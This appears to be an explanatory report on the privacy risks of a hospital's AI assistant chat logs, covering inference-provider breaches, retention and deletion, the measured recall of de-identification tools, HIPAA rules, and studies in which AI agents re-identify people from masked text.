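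At the other two companies, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR setting, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Either the providers stored text they had promised not to keep, or the attackers copied it as it passed through. The second explanation fits Moore's comment that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". It also limits what the hospital can learn about logs from the experiment, because an attacker who copies text as it passes through can steal conversations from an operator that keeps no log.

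Some of the leaks did not involve theft. On one marketplace, where requests go to whichever seller offers the lowest price, sellers could switch on logging and keep customers' prompts. At a Chinese AI company, systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts that the team sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or ZDR. The Chinese company MiniMax then explained that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them in security logs and visited some of them automatically. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or responses had reached outsiders. However, The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says Dragos identified MiniMax as the company whose cloud systems had exposed confidential data, even from users who had opted out of storage.

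Whichever account is right, MiniMax's own explanation is a problem for anyone who defends monitoring. In that explanation, a security system recorded traffic that customers had asked the company not to keep. A link can be as sensitive as a message if it opens a private document or resets a password. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that attackers got into Phala, another host, through a monitoring dashboard. Phala's main selling point is hardware that should keep prompts secret even from Phala, but the dashboard was outside that protection and the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed it.

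OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, responded by removing three of them. *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (OpenRouter, 2026) reports that the company also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, the entry points through which hosts offer particular models, in some cases only as a precaution. The removed hosts are not a representative sample. Miller notes that hosts using protective hardware like Phala's together carry 0.5% or less of OpenRouter's traffic, yet Phala was apparently one of the three. A hospital that deals directly with a large provider may face different odds from a customer of the cheapest reseller, and the experiment does not measure those odds. Dragos did not choose the targets at random. The experiment could detect only thieves who used the bait, so the three break-ins are a minimum.

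Stored logs have leaked as well. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, some of which contained users' chats in plain text. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it, but it is unknown whether anyone else had copied the data first.

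The nearest precedent for the harm a thief can do with intimate records is the data breach at Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics. An intruder copied the records of about 33,000 patients, including therapists' notes, and in October 2020 began writing to patients individually, threatening to publish their notes unless they paid 200 euros within a day. A hospital AI assistant's log could be used for the same crime because it contains the patient's own words about an illness, along with the phone number and email address a blackmailer needs.

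### A change of owner

When a company becomes insolvent, its creditors have an interest in selling its logs as assets. Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots as companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its users had confided in those chatbots for years, and some of the lawsuits against the company concerned users who died as minors. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reported that 42 US attorneys general objected to a sale of the conversations.

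In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. Character.AI says that user data will move to the buyer with the service, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. So the objectors' concern had some effect for children, but adults' conversations are to pass to an owner they did not choose. The planned transfer is documented, but misuse by the new owner is only a fear, and the buyer may treat the chats more carefully than a company that was running out of money.

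A public hospital is unlikely to auction its records, but its AI assistant may come from a start-up. If that company holds a copy of the log, the hospital's privacy risk depends partly on the company's finances. The hospital's contract can require the supplier to delete the copy if it becomes insolvent, but that promise is harder to enforce against a firm with no money and no staff.

### Whether people write less freely

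A log can do harm even if nobody ever reads it, because people who believe they are being watched may keep things to themselves. The best evidence comes from comparing internet use before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely US intelligence agencies monitored the internet. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism. Views had been rising before the revelations, but fell abruptly afterward and then kept declining. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker found that people became less likely to search Google for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms also fell.

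Both studies compare behaviour before and after one event, so something else that happened in the same month could explain part of the change. They also concern a secret government programme that dominated the news for weeks, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to a line in a hospital's privacy notice.

The evidence on chatbots suggests a weaker effect, or at least a less visible one. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Yet many of them had discussed their health anyway. WildChat's contributors disclosed personal details after agreeing to share their chats with researchers. But neither source records the questions people decided not to ask. For example, someone who discussed her diabetes but left out her drinking would appear in the survey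 as a user who talks freely about health.

In a hospital, this kind of silence is a medical risk. If Marta had worried that her employer might read the log, she could have asked for an earlier appointment without mentioning the blackout at the wheel, and the assistant would have had no reason to tell her to stop driving. Studies have documented people holding back in their searches and Wikipedia reading. It is reasonable to fear the same with medical chatbots, but there are no good measurements yet. The hospital could make its own, using only monthly totals, by comparing how often patients raise alcohol, drugs or mental health before and after it changes its notice.

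### What deletion prevents and what it cannot undo

Once a log is deleted, nobody can steal, subpoena, sell or browse it, which is the whole case for a short retention period. Deletion helps much less after one of these things has happened, because it doesn't erase other people's copies or undo decisions they have already made.

| Route | State of the evidence | Deletion before the event | Deletion after the event |
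|---|---|---|---|
| Court order | Documented for chatbot logs | Leaves nothing to hand over | Unlawful while the order stands; the other side's copy remains |
| Police request | Documented for chatbot accounts; prosecutions over health so far rest on other messages | Leaves nothing to hand over | The police keep their copy |
| Reading by contractors or staff | Reading documented; abuse of chats feared | Prevents it | Stops further reading, but readers remember |
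| Theft or leak | Documented, for live requests and for stored logs | Limits the loss to traffic during the break-in | The thief's copy remains |
| Sale in insolvency | Planned transfer documented; later misuse feared | Leaves nothing to sell | Depends on the buyer |
| Writing less freely | Documented for searches; feared for medical chatbots | Helps only if people know of it and believe it | Cannot recover what people never wrote |

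Harm can appear long after a breach. The first intrusion at Vastaamo was in 2018, nearly two years before patients received the blackmail letters. Deleting old records in 2019 would not have helped the patients whose notes the thief already had. Deletion is also fully effective only if it reaches every copy. If the hospital empties its log on day 30 but has sent conversations to a contractor or used them to train a model, part of what Marta wrote still exists elsewhere.

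The hospital cannot reliably estimate its yearly chance of a break-in from the evidence above, but it can compare retention periods by how many conversations a single theft would expose. A thief who copies the store once gets 100,000 conversations from a 30-day log, 300,000 from a 90-day log and 1.2 million from a year's log. The thief may also stay and copy new conversations as they arrive, whatever the retention period. An intruder who went unnoticed for four months, about as long as the oldest break-in that Dragos found, could collect 400,000 conversations even if the hospital stored none.

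That intruder would leave with 500,000 conversations if the hospital kept 30 days of text and 1.6 million if it kept a year. Moving from a year to 30 days is well worth it because it cuts the loss by more than two-thirds. Moving from 30 days to nothing would cut it by another fifth and end the hospital's ability to investigate most complaints. Against such an intruder, the hospital would gain more by noticing the break-in sooner, and planted secrets like Moore's are an inexpensive way to do that. It could add a few invented patients to its own log, with phone numbers and email addresses that nobody else uses, and treat any call or message to them as a sign of theft.

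The harm depends on more than the number of conversations in the log, because a thief profits most from entries that combine a secret with a way to reach the person. Marta's entry has both. Without her name, phone number and email address, a blackmailer on another continent would have no easy way to identify or contact her. If software can find these direct identifiers, removing them offers real protection against remote thieves but very little against people who know her.

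## Removing identifiers automatically and measuring what is missed

The hospital should remove identifiers before it stores the text, but no software finds them all. The best evidence of how many identifiers software misses comes from tests on doctors' notes, which are written differently from what patients write.

### From detection to replacement

De-identification software finds text that may be an identifier, classifies it (for example, as a name, date or phone number) and then deletes, masks or replaces it. Suppose Marta typed "I'm Marta Lindqvist, ring me on 07700 900123". Deletion leaves "I'm, ring me on", which is hard to read. Masking gives "I'm NAME, ring me on PHONE". Replacement gives "I'm Helen Okafor, ring me on 07700 900456", which reads like an ordinary message.

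The oldest detectors are pattern rules, which describe the shape of an identifier, such as an @ sign between two strings of letters. They are fast and dependable for identifiers with a fixed format, but surnames don't have one. A trained tagger learns from examples that people have labelled, and uses the surrounding words to decide how to label each word. On Korean clinical notes, *De-identification of clinical notes with pseudo-labeling* found that pattern rules caught 83% of names and a trained tagger caught 93%, but the tagger did no better than the rules on numbers.

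OpenAI (2026) released a free model called Privacy Filter, which is small enough to run on a laptop. It estimates how likely each word, or part of a word, is to belong to each of eight categories, such as private phone numbers. It then chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the passage, which helps it treat the parts of a phone number as one item. The model only labels identifiers, and what happens to them depends on the surrounding software. OpenAI warns that the result does not guarantee anonymity.

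A large language model can do the same job from written instructions, which the hospital can change in minutes without training anything. But it is slower and more expensive to run, and its answer is sometimes unusable. Many systems combine all three methods.

### Recall, precision and F1

Testers begin with an answer key, a set of texts in which people have marked every identifier. They then count the identifiers that the tool found (true positives, TP), those it missed (false negatives, FN) and the harmless words it removed by mistake (false positives, FP). Three measures follow:

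- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Low recall harms privacy because every identifier the tool misses stays in the log, where a thief could read it. When precision is low, the tool also removes words that aren't identifiers, which makes the log less useful. If it mistakes the name of Marta's epilepsy drug for a surname and removes it, nobody's privacy suffers, but an investigator may be unable to tell what the assistant advised her about.

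F1 combines precision and recall and treats them as equally important, which makes it a poor measure of privacy. A tool with 99% recall and 80% precision has an F1 of 0.885, and so does a tool with 80% recall and 99% precision. At the hospital, 99% recall means 5,000 missed identifiers a month and 80% recall means 100,000. Under F2, a variant that gives recall more weight, the same two tools score 0.945 and 0.832.

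Many tools let users trade precision for recall. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, combined a locally run language model with other detectors and tested two settings on nursing notes. The recall-first setting found 98.9% of identifiers, but only about 54% of what it removed was an identifier. The precision-first setting found 96.5% of identifiers, and 83.2% of what it removed was an identifier.

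If the hospital got the same rates, the recall-first setting would miss 5,500 identifiers a month and wrongly remove about four harmless items per conversation. The precision-first setting would miss 17,500 a month and wrongly remove about one per conversation. For a log that people read only after a conversation is flagged, the recall-first setting is probably the better choice, as long as it doesn't remove drug names and doses.

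All these figures depend on the answer key, and keys differ in what they label as an identifier. Some include the last four digits of a credit card number, for example, and others don't. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) had a language model relabel two common test sets according to one detailed definition. In five categories of one set, including passport and credit card numbers, between 59% and 86% of the positive examples were positive only in the original key. One was a reminder to bring "YV9022888", which is labeled a passport number in the original key although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. A tool's recall can therefore change by many points just because the key changed, so a ranking of tools from different studies means little.

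### Results on hospital notes

Clinical text is the best-measured case because researchers have long wanted to share hospital notes and had to protect the patients first. *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record* (Meystre, Friedlin and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 15 years of attempts to automate work that people often still did by hand. In the 2014 i2b2/UTHealth shared task, a research competition, ten teams compared their tools using a shared set of 1,304 records of 296 patients, prepared by the organisers, Amber Stubbs, Christopher Kotfila and Özlem Uzuner. Three teams scored an F1 above 0.90, and the most successful combined hand-written rules with a statistical tagger.

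Newer studies compare language models with dedicated tools. Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, tested both on 3,650 records from a group of British hospitals, in which clinicians had marked 17,496 identifying words. The table gives the recall of six of the tools for four types of identifier.

| Tool | Names | Dates | Record numbers | Phone numbers |
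|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure's de-identification service | 97.6% | 98.1% | 91.3% | 97.2% |
| RoBERTa tagger trained on i2b2 records | 97.9% | 97.2% | 92.4% | 99.4% |
| AnonCAT tagger, as supplied | 98.1% | 82.4% | 52.8% | 23.6% |
| AnonCAT tagger, after local training | 78.5% | 95.4% | 91.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 98.8% | 97.0% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, a small language model | 100% | 98.0% | 98.9% | 100% |

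Llama 3 8B seems to be the best, but even at its best setting, only about 8% of the text it removed was identifying. Microsoft's service had the highest F1, with 95.0% recall and 92.8% precision across all types of identifier. People miss identifiers too. When Kuo and colleagues scored one clinician's marking against another's, recall was 98.6%.

The language models in that comparison are now old. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues tested newer ones in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), using 100 notes with 5,322 identifiers from the cancer service of a Texas children's hospital. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96.0% of the identifiers with 88.3% precision. DeepSeek V3.2 found 98.3%, but made more than three times as many wrong removals as Claude. Pattern rules alone found 57.4%, with 96.4% precision.

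TiDE, a dedicated tool from Stanford, found 75.9% of the identifiers in these notes. TiDE normally also has a list of each patient's known details, but the researchers withheld it so that every tool had the same information. TiDE found every medical record number but only 47.9% of phone numbers, because its rules did not cover the formats staff used for pager codes and internal extensions. Dates made up 72% of the identifiers, so a tool's overall rate mostly measures how well it finds dates.

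Even the best language models have trouble finding places and local codes. In the Texas notes, these models found 69 to 99% of geographic details and only 50 to 78% of miscellaneous identifying codes. *SHIELD* (2026) tested four language models on 1,381 varied clinical notes with 10,229 identifiers. One found 97% of dates and 96% of phone numbers, but none found more than 66% of locations.

### Moving a tool to a new hospital

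A tool may do much worse in a hospital whose formats and abbreviations differ from those it was developed on. AnonCAT as supplied found fewer than a quarter of the phone numbers in the British records, mostly because it did not recognise the hospitals' internal extensions and bleep numbers. After training on 365 local examples, it found nearly all of them, but its recall for names fell from 98.1% to 78.5%, perhaps because it had lost some of its earlier learning. Anyone who retrains a tool to improve its detection of one type of identifier should retest all the others.

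Tools do not always perform worse on records from a new place. The RoBERTa tagger was trained on American records and found 99.4% of phone numbers in the British ones without adjustment. Performance can also vary between types of record from the same hospitals. GPT-4's F1 was 0.949 on the British hospitals' tissue reports, which follow a template, and 0.672 on their free-form reports of bone and joint X-rays.

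Burkin found that one widely available tool, from Stanford and Penn, had a recall of about 96% on nursing notes but 74% on discharge summaries. On the summaries, it did worse than Burkin's own system almost entirely because of artificially generated names. Every tool in the comparison exceeded 99% on the other labels. A single unfamiliar type of identifier can therefore lower overall recall by 20 points.

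A hospital that uses a language model can add local knowledge to the prompt. Palacios and colleagues looked at 211 identifiers that Sonnet had missed and found that 61 were specific to the institution, such as the abbreviation "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital or the name of a building. When they named four such categories in the prompt, those 61 misses fell to 13. Precision also fell because the model removed more clinical content, but adding examples of what to keep restored some of the lost precision. The researchers wrote the new prompt after studying errors in the same notes, so the gain may be smaller on other notes.

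The annotators who made the answer key had missed many of the same local terms. Correcting the key for the ten notes where it disagreed most with the models added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. Recall with the basic prompt on those notes then fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. These were the worst cases, so a typical note would need a smaller correction. Still, if annotators and software tend to miss the same things, published recall figures are probably somewhat too high.

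### What US health law accepts

Under the privacy rule of HIPAA, the US federal law on health records, a hospital can de-identify data in only two ways. Data that meets the requirements of either one is no longer subject to the rule.

The route called Safe Harbor is a checklist. The hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier that relate to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employer or household:

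- names, places smaller than a state (apart from the first three digits of most postcodes), and dates more exact than a year, along with ages over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle identifiers, device identifiers, biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs
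- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that somebody could identify the patient from what remains. Besides the five direct identifiers Marta typed, her portal account, her IP address, the name Millbrook and the exact dates of her appointments must be removed from her entry. Her age of 58 can stay. Her job is less clear, because the list covers "school bus driver" only if it counts as a unique characteristic, the last item on the list. Palacios and colleagues argue that this item also covers hospital abbreviations and building names.

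The other route, Expert Determination, requires someone with suitable statistical knowledge to conclude that the risk of identification is very small, and to document the analysis. It suits automated de-identification better than Safe Harbor does. Safe Harbor, taken literally, allows no errors, so a log with 5,000 missed names and numbers does not meet it. An expert can consider the tool's measured recall, who will receive the data, and the details in a story that no tool removes.

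### Hiding in plain sight

If a tool has replaced every other name in a log with NAME, a missed name like "Marta Lindqvist" is obviously real. Replacing the other names with invented ones makes it hard for a reader to tell that the missed one is genuine. Researchers call this method hiding in plain sight. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes it in regular use, with TiDE looking for identifiers and a further step replacing those it finds with substitutes.

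Carrell, Cronkite and colleagues (2019), in *The machine giveth and the machine taketh away*, tested how well this protection survives a deliberate attack. In their scenario, a health care organisation had de-identified 800 outpatient notes by using a trained tagger to find identifiers and replacing them with realistic substitutes. The attacker imitated this method by labelling what looked like identifiers in some of the notes, training a new tagger on them and running it on the rest. If the new tagger overlooked a name, the original tagger had quite possibly overlooked it too, so that name was more likely to be real. This "parrot attack" exposed about two-thirds of the identifiers that the original tagger had missed.

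Human readers did worse in another experiment by Carrell's group, in which four readers searched de-identified notes from two health care organisations for real identifiers. On average, they found 27% of the real identifiers, and 37% of their guesses were right. They found 23% of the real patient names, but 57% of their guesses at names were right.

At 99% recall, the hospital's log would contain 5,000 missed identifiers a month, all of them easy to spot if the detected ones were masked. If the detected ones were replaced with substitutes instead, and the experimental rates applied, human readers would find about 1,300 of the missed identifiers and an attacker with a tagger would find about 3,300. So hiding in plain sight is useful against a curious member of staff, but a thief with some technical skill can undo most of the protection.

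Using the same substitute for a name every time makes any missed instance easier to recognise. If the software changes "Marta" to "Helen" eight times in a document and misses the ninth, a reader can infer that "Marta" is the real name. Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, tried picking a new substitute about half the time, so that several names appear and the real one does not stand out. In simulations with a tool that missed 0.1% of identifiers, the share of documents with a recognisable leak fell from 27.1% to 0.1%.

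A leak counted as recognisable when the missed mentions outnumbered uses of the most repeated substitute, so this measures how conspicuous a miss is and does not test against a real attacker. The main collection averaged about 400 critical identifiers per document, which gives a tool far more chances to miss one than a chat with five.

Replacing the same identifier with different substitutes would interfere with the hospital's monitoring. An investigator needs to know that one account asked about eleven different record numbers, but with changing substitutes, one record number can look like several. The hospital would have to count record numbers before replacing them. It should also label the stored text as containing invented details, as Osborne and colleagues do, because somebody might otherwise call the phone number that the software gave to Helen Okafor.

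### How far the clinical figures carry over to chats

Hospital notes and chat logs identify different people. Of the 6,901 identifying name words in the British records, only 31 belonged to patients and the rest to health professionals. In the hospital's chat log, most names will be patients' own, typed on a phone by people who may be ill, in a hurry or writing in a second language.

Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how messy writing affects detectors. They inserted invented identifiers into 100 clean texts and 560 messy ones containing typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation, slang or two languages in one sentence. The table gives the recall of Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines pattern rules with a tagger, and of Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model.

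| Identifier | Presidio, clean | Presidio, messy | Qwen, clean | Qwen, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 96.7% | 95.1% | 73.3% | 77.7% |
| Location | 72.5% | 45.7% | 93.8% | 47.1% |
| Email address | 100% | 95.2% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Phone number | 80.0% | 76.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Social security number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.2% |
| Credit card number | 90.0% | 70.0% | 100% | 54.3% |

Qwen often labelled credit card numbers as social security numbers and treated a town as part of a street address. The study counts both as misses, but a tool that masks whatever the model finds would have removed the text anyway. Other failures would leave identifiers in the log. Presidio's rules did not recognise an email address written with "at" and "dot", and Qwen sometimes found nothing in very informal messages. The scoring was also lenient in giving a tool full credit for finding only part of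 an identifier.

In a chat, the words that explain an identifier are often in a different message. OpenAI found that Privacy Filter caught 91.9% of phone numbers when a clue such as "my home landline number" came just before the number, but 57.4% when the clue came after it and 31.8% when there was no clue. If the assistant asks for Marta's mobile number and she answers with digits alone, the tool should process both messages together. The clue also has to be close to the identifier, because recall fell as the distance between them grew.

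Recall in the same tests varied widely between languages. When a clue came just before the identifier, recall was 95.6% in English, 79.3% in Russian, 74.1% in Bengali and 71.5% in Turkish. Odd formatting caused similar losses. Privacy Filter's recall was 67.4% when people spelled out digits as words, and 63.1% when they put unusual spaces inside an identifier. Its recall was 96.5% for passwords and access keys in program code, though about a quarter of what it marked there was harmless. Code matters a great deal to the operator of a coding assistant, who also has to redact the calls that an agent makes to other software.

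Language models detect partial identifiers, such as "J. Smith", better than rules do. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages. Presidio found 23% of complete identifiers and 2% of partial ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84% of the partial ones. Presidio scored so low partly because the test includes 51 types of personal information, many of which its rules were not designed to detect.

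OpenAI also tested Privacy Filter on a set of invented medical consultations and legal questions, the test material most like a patient's message. The released model had a recall of 79.5% on this set, against 98% on a general test set. After training on a tenth of the available examples, its recall rose to 96%. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an outside evaluation across 32 datasets, found that a smaller tagger outperformed Privacy Filter after training on about 500 labelled examples of general English text, or about 1,000 of medical text. A hospital could label that many messages in a few weeks, and would probably gain more from this than from a long search for the best tool.

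None of these tests measured recall on real patients' messages to an assistant, so the hospital has to measure that itself. Suppose two people mark every identifier in 400 conversations and find about 2,000. If the tool misses 20 of them, its recall is 99%, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, assuming the misses are independent.

### How many conversations would contain a miss

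At 99% recall, the tool misses 5,000 of the hospital's 500,000 identifiers each month. If misses are independent, the chance that it finds all five identifiers in a conversation is 0.99^5, or 95.1%. The other 4.9% of conversations, about 4,900 a month, contain at least one missed identifier. At 95% recall, the tool misses 25,000 identifiers a month, and 22.6% of conversations contain at least one.

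In practice, a tool's misses are concentrated in certain conversations. Qwen gave an unusable answer for 14 of the 560 messy texts, or 2.5%, and so missed every identifier in them. Other conversations are in a language or style that the tool handles badly. A tool may also miss a patient's unusual name in every conversation. Different models also tend to miss the same identifiers. Of the identifiers that the four best language models missed in the Texas notes, about a fifth were missed by all four. If their misses had been independent, almost none would have been. Running a second model over the text therefore helps less than multiplying the two models' miss rates would suggest.

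For a given recall, clustered misses affect fewer conversations but reveal more in each. If all 5,000 misses came five at a time, they would affect 1,000 conversations instead of 4,900, but from each one a blackmailer could learn the patient's name, phone number and email address along with the secret. If misses were independent, only about 100 conversations a month would contain two or more missed identifiers.

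Clustering can also concentrate the harm on one group of patients. Suppose the tool finds 99.9% of identifiers in 95,000 conversations and only 82% in 5,000 conversations in languages it handles badly. Its overall recall is still 99%, but 63% of the conversations in those languages contain a miss, compared with 0.5% of the rest. The hospital should therefore report recall separately for each language and type of identifier, and count conversations with any miss as well as missed identifiers. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* took this approach with 3,000 emergency department notes, and found that its best model left at least one name in only four of them.

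Pseudonyms make each miss more serious because they link a patient's conversations. Marta's nine conversations under the token K-7731 contain 45 identifiers. At 99% recall, and if misses are independent, the tool has a 36% chance of missing at least one. If it misses her name, a thief can attach it to everything else under the token, including the blackout at the wheel. The hospital can reduce this risk by giving each patient a new token every week or month, but it can then no longer spot misuse that develops over longer periods.

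The hospital can prevent some of these failures. Software can detect when a language model's answer is unusable and hold the conversation back until another attempt succeeds. The hospital also knows which patient has signed in, so it can search her messages for the exact name, phone number, email address and record number in her file before the general tool runs. Giving TiDE a list of these details made almost no difference in a check on 49 other notes from the Texas hospital, with recall between 97% and 98% either way. The list may help more in a chat, where patients mostly type their own details, but it won't catch a misspelt surname or the name of a neighbour.

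## Testing whether de-identified text can still be traced to a person

Even if the hospital's software finds all 500,000 of the month's identifiers, Marta's colleagues would still recognise her from her age, job and town. Recall can't measure this risk because it counts only the identifiers that annotators marked. The hospital has to try to trace some patients to learn how many remain traceable.

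### How ordinary details single somebody out

Each detail in a text reduces the number of people it could describe. In a county of 50,000, a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 leaves about five candidates. If the text also mentions an occupation that 1 person in 200 has, the expected number of residents with both is 5 ÷ 200, or 0.025. The text already describes one such person, and the chance that there is a second is about 2.5%, so a match is probably unique.

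The calculation assumes the details are independent. If the disease comes from a chemical that only one trade uses, all five patients may have the same job, in which case knowing the job doesn't narrow the list. Other combinations are rarer than calculated, such as a disease of old age and a job that most people leave by 40.

Common details can also identify a person if there are enough of them. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that sex, date of birth and postcode together single out 87% of Americans. She also found the Massachusetts governor's medical records in a dataset without names. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits her work with shaping the Safe Harbor checklist in US health law.

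Someone could find Marta without knowing about her illness. If Millbrook has 20,000 residents, 20 of them drive school buses, and 1 driver in 50 is 58, the expected number of 58-year-old drivers is 0.4. Someone who knows only her age and job can therefore pick out her entry and learn about the blackouts. A rare disease, by contrast, helps an attacker only if they already know the diagnosis or have a list of patients. Palacios and colleagues give an example from children's cancer care, where the name of a specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment can together identify a child even after every standard identifier has been removed.

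Even when a description fits only one person, an attacker has to link it to a name, and re-identification studies differ in how much of this they test. Some only infer an attribute that the text never states, such as the writer's age or neighbourhood. Others match the text against a list of known candidates, such as a hospital's patients. A few use public sources to name the writer without such a list. A success rate means little unless the reader knows which task the study tested and how many candidates there were.

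### Re-identifying patients from clinical notes

Jiang and colleagues combined inference with matching. They collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a large New York hospital, and de-identified them with a tool called Philter. They trained a small language model on the notes of 80% of the patients to predict six attributes: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether their area was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note. The model then predicted these attributes for about 17,000 other patients. For each of these patients, a simulated attacker looked up everyone in a complete patient database who matched the predictions and picked one at random.

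The chance of success is the chance that the group contains the right patient, divided by the size of the group. If a group of 100 contains the right patient 34% of the time, the chance of success is 0.34%. The attack's best result was also 0.34%, about 37 times the 0.0091% that the researchers got by guessing the most common value of each attribute.

At that rate, the attacker would guess correctly for about 58 of the 17,000 patients but wouldn't know which guesses were right, so the list would be of little use for blackmail. The rate is a calculated probability, and nobody confirmed individual matches.

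The attack relied on a hospital's complete patient list and thousands of its notes to train a model. Few outsiders have these, although predictions beat chance after only 1,000 examples. In other ways, the attack was weaker than a real one could be. The language model was small and old, and a real attacker would not choose at random from the final group. A capable AI agent could find a hobby or a family detail in the note and search for it online.

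Jiang and colleagues estimate that a risk of 0.34% would expose more than 800,000 of the 278 million Americans who live in cities. That estimate holds only if someone tries to match each hospital's notes to a list of that hospital's own patients. In a national list, far more people would fit the same predictions, and the chance of picking the right person would be much smaller.

On inference alone, the model predicted sex correctly for more than 99.7% of notes. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, its predictions of the patient's borough scored 58.6 from the diagnosis alone, 78.4 from the de-identified note and 82.8 from the original note. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the risk comes from the medical and everyday content that de-identification leaves in place. However, the score for the original notes is surprisingly low, which implies that few of them contained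 an address the model could use. Removing addresses therefore had little effect.

In *DIRI*, Morris and colleagues (2024) reported a much higher rate of matching. They de-identified notes from Weill Cornell Medicine with three different tools and asked a language model which patient each note was about. The model re-identified 9% of the notes even after the best tool had masked all the identifiers. This rate is 26 times the rate for NYU's notes, but the ratio doesn't measure their relative risk, because both rates depend on the number of candidates and on what the attacker knew about each one.

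Training a model on de-identified text creates a further risk. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a person's record and tries to work out whether it was in a model's training data. *De-identification is not enough* describes a successful attack on a classifier trained on de-identified notes. Membership alone can be sensitive. If the hospital trained a classifier only on conversations about addiction, proof that Marta's messages were in the training data would reveal that she had discussed addiction. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) adds that occupation, place, family relationships and a long medical history can leave sensitive facts recoverable after de-identification.

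### Naming people from their conversations

An early warning came in 2006, when the internet company AOL published its users' searches with numbers in place of their names. Within days, The New York Times had traced one of the numbers to a woman in Georgia. This took reporters some skill and effort, and the need for such work protected most other people in such datasets for a long time.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave 40 of the AOL search histories to an AI agent with web access. They chose histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, and left out any in which users had searched for their own names. The agent named 10 people whom the researchers could confirm from public records. Naming the person behind a history links them to every search in it, including any about illness, debt or a family crisis.

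Conversations may be more revealing than searches because the assistant asks questions. If Marta writes only that she blacked out, the assistant may ask where it happened, and her answer may mention the school bus. Ko and colleagues also tested ChatGPT logs. They used software to choose 30 conversations with personal content from 1,916 sessions, then masked the names, email addresses and file paths. The agent named one person. It started with a rough location and an employer, narrowed the search by job and research topic, then compared the dates of events in the chats with public career histories. The logs came from a group of at most 12 people, so the researchers could check that the answer was right. For most of the other conversations, the agent could only narrow the search to a broad group of candidates.

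In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI interviewer had held with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the 125 scientists interviewed had mentioned published work, and used AI agents to search for it. The agents found the right publication for six of the 24. A thesis identified the interviewee because it had only one author, while a paper with several authors might only narrow the number of possible people. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

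Some of the interviewees had criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own technical skills. Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that it considered the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A hospital could not give the same answer, because patients do not agree to publication by seeking an appointment.

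In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) later tried to identify 33 of the same scientists. They judged that their agent named nine correctly and two wrongly, and it gave no answer for the rest. Li's six matches are 25% of the interviews she tried to trace and 5% of all 125 scientists. For Lermen's nine, the shares are 27% and 7%. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the matches against a list of participants, so both counts rely on the researchers' own judgement.

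For a larger test in which the correct identities were known, Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of what each person had written. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%) and misidentified 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

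They then matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against a list of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they allowed only 1 wrong guess in 100, their method found 45.1% of the right accounts, while an older statistical method found 0.1%. Adding more accounts to the list gave people surprisingly little protection. With 1 wrong guess in 10 allowed, the share of people found fell from 68.3% to 55.2% as the list grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000.

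The amount of text made more difference. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched people's comments in one film forum on Reddit to their comments in others. At the same error rate, they matched 3.1% of the people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. An attacker who can't identify Marta from one of the nine conversations under her token may therefore be able to identify her from all nine.

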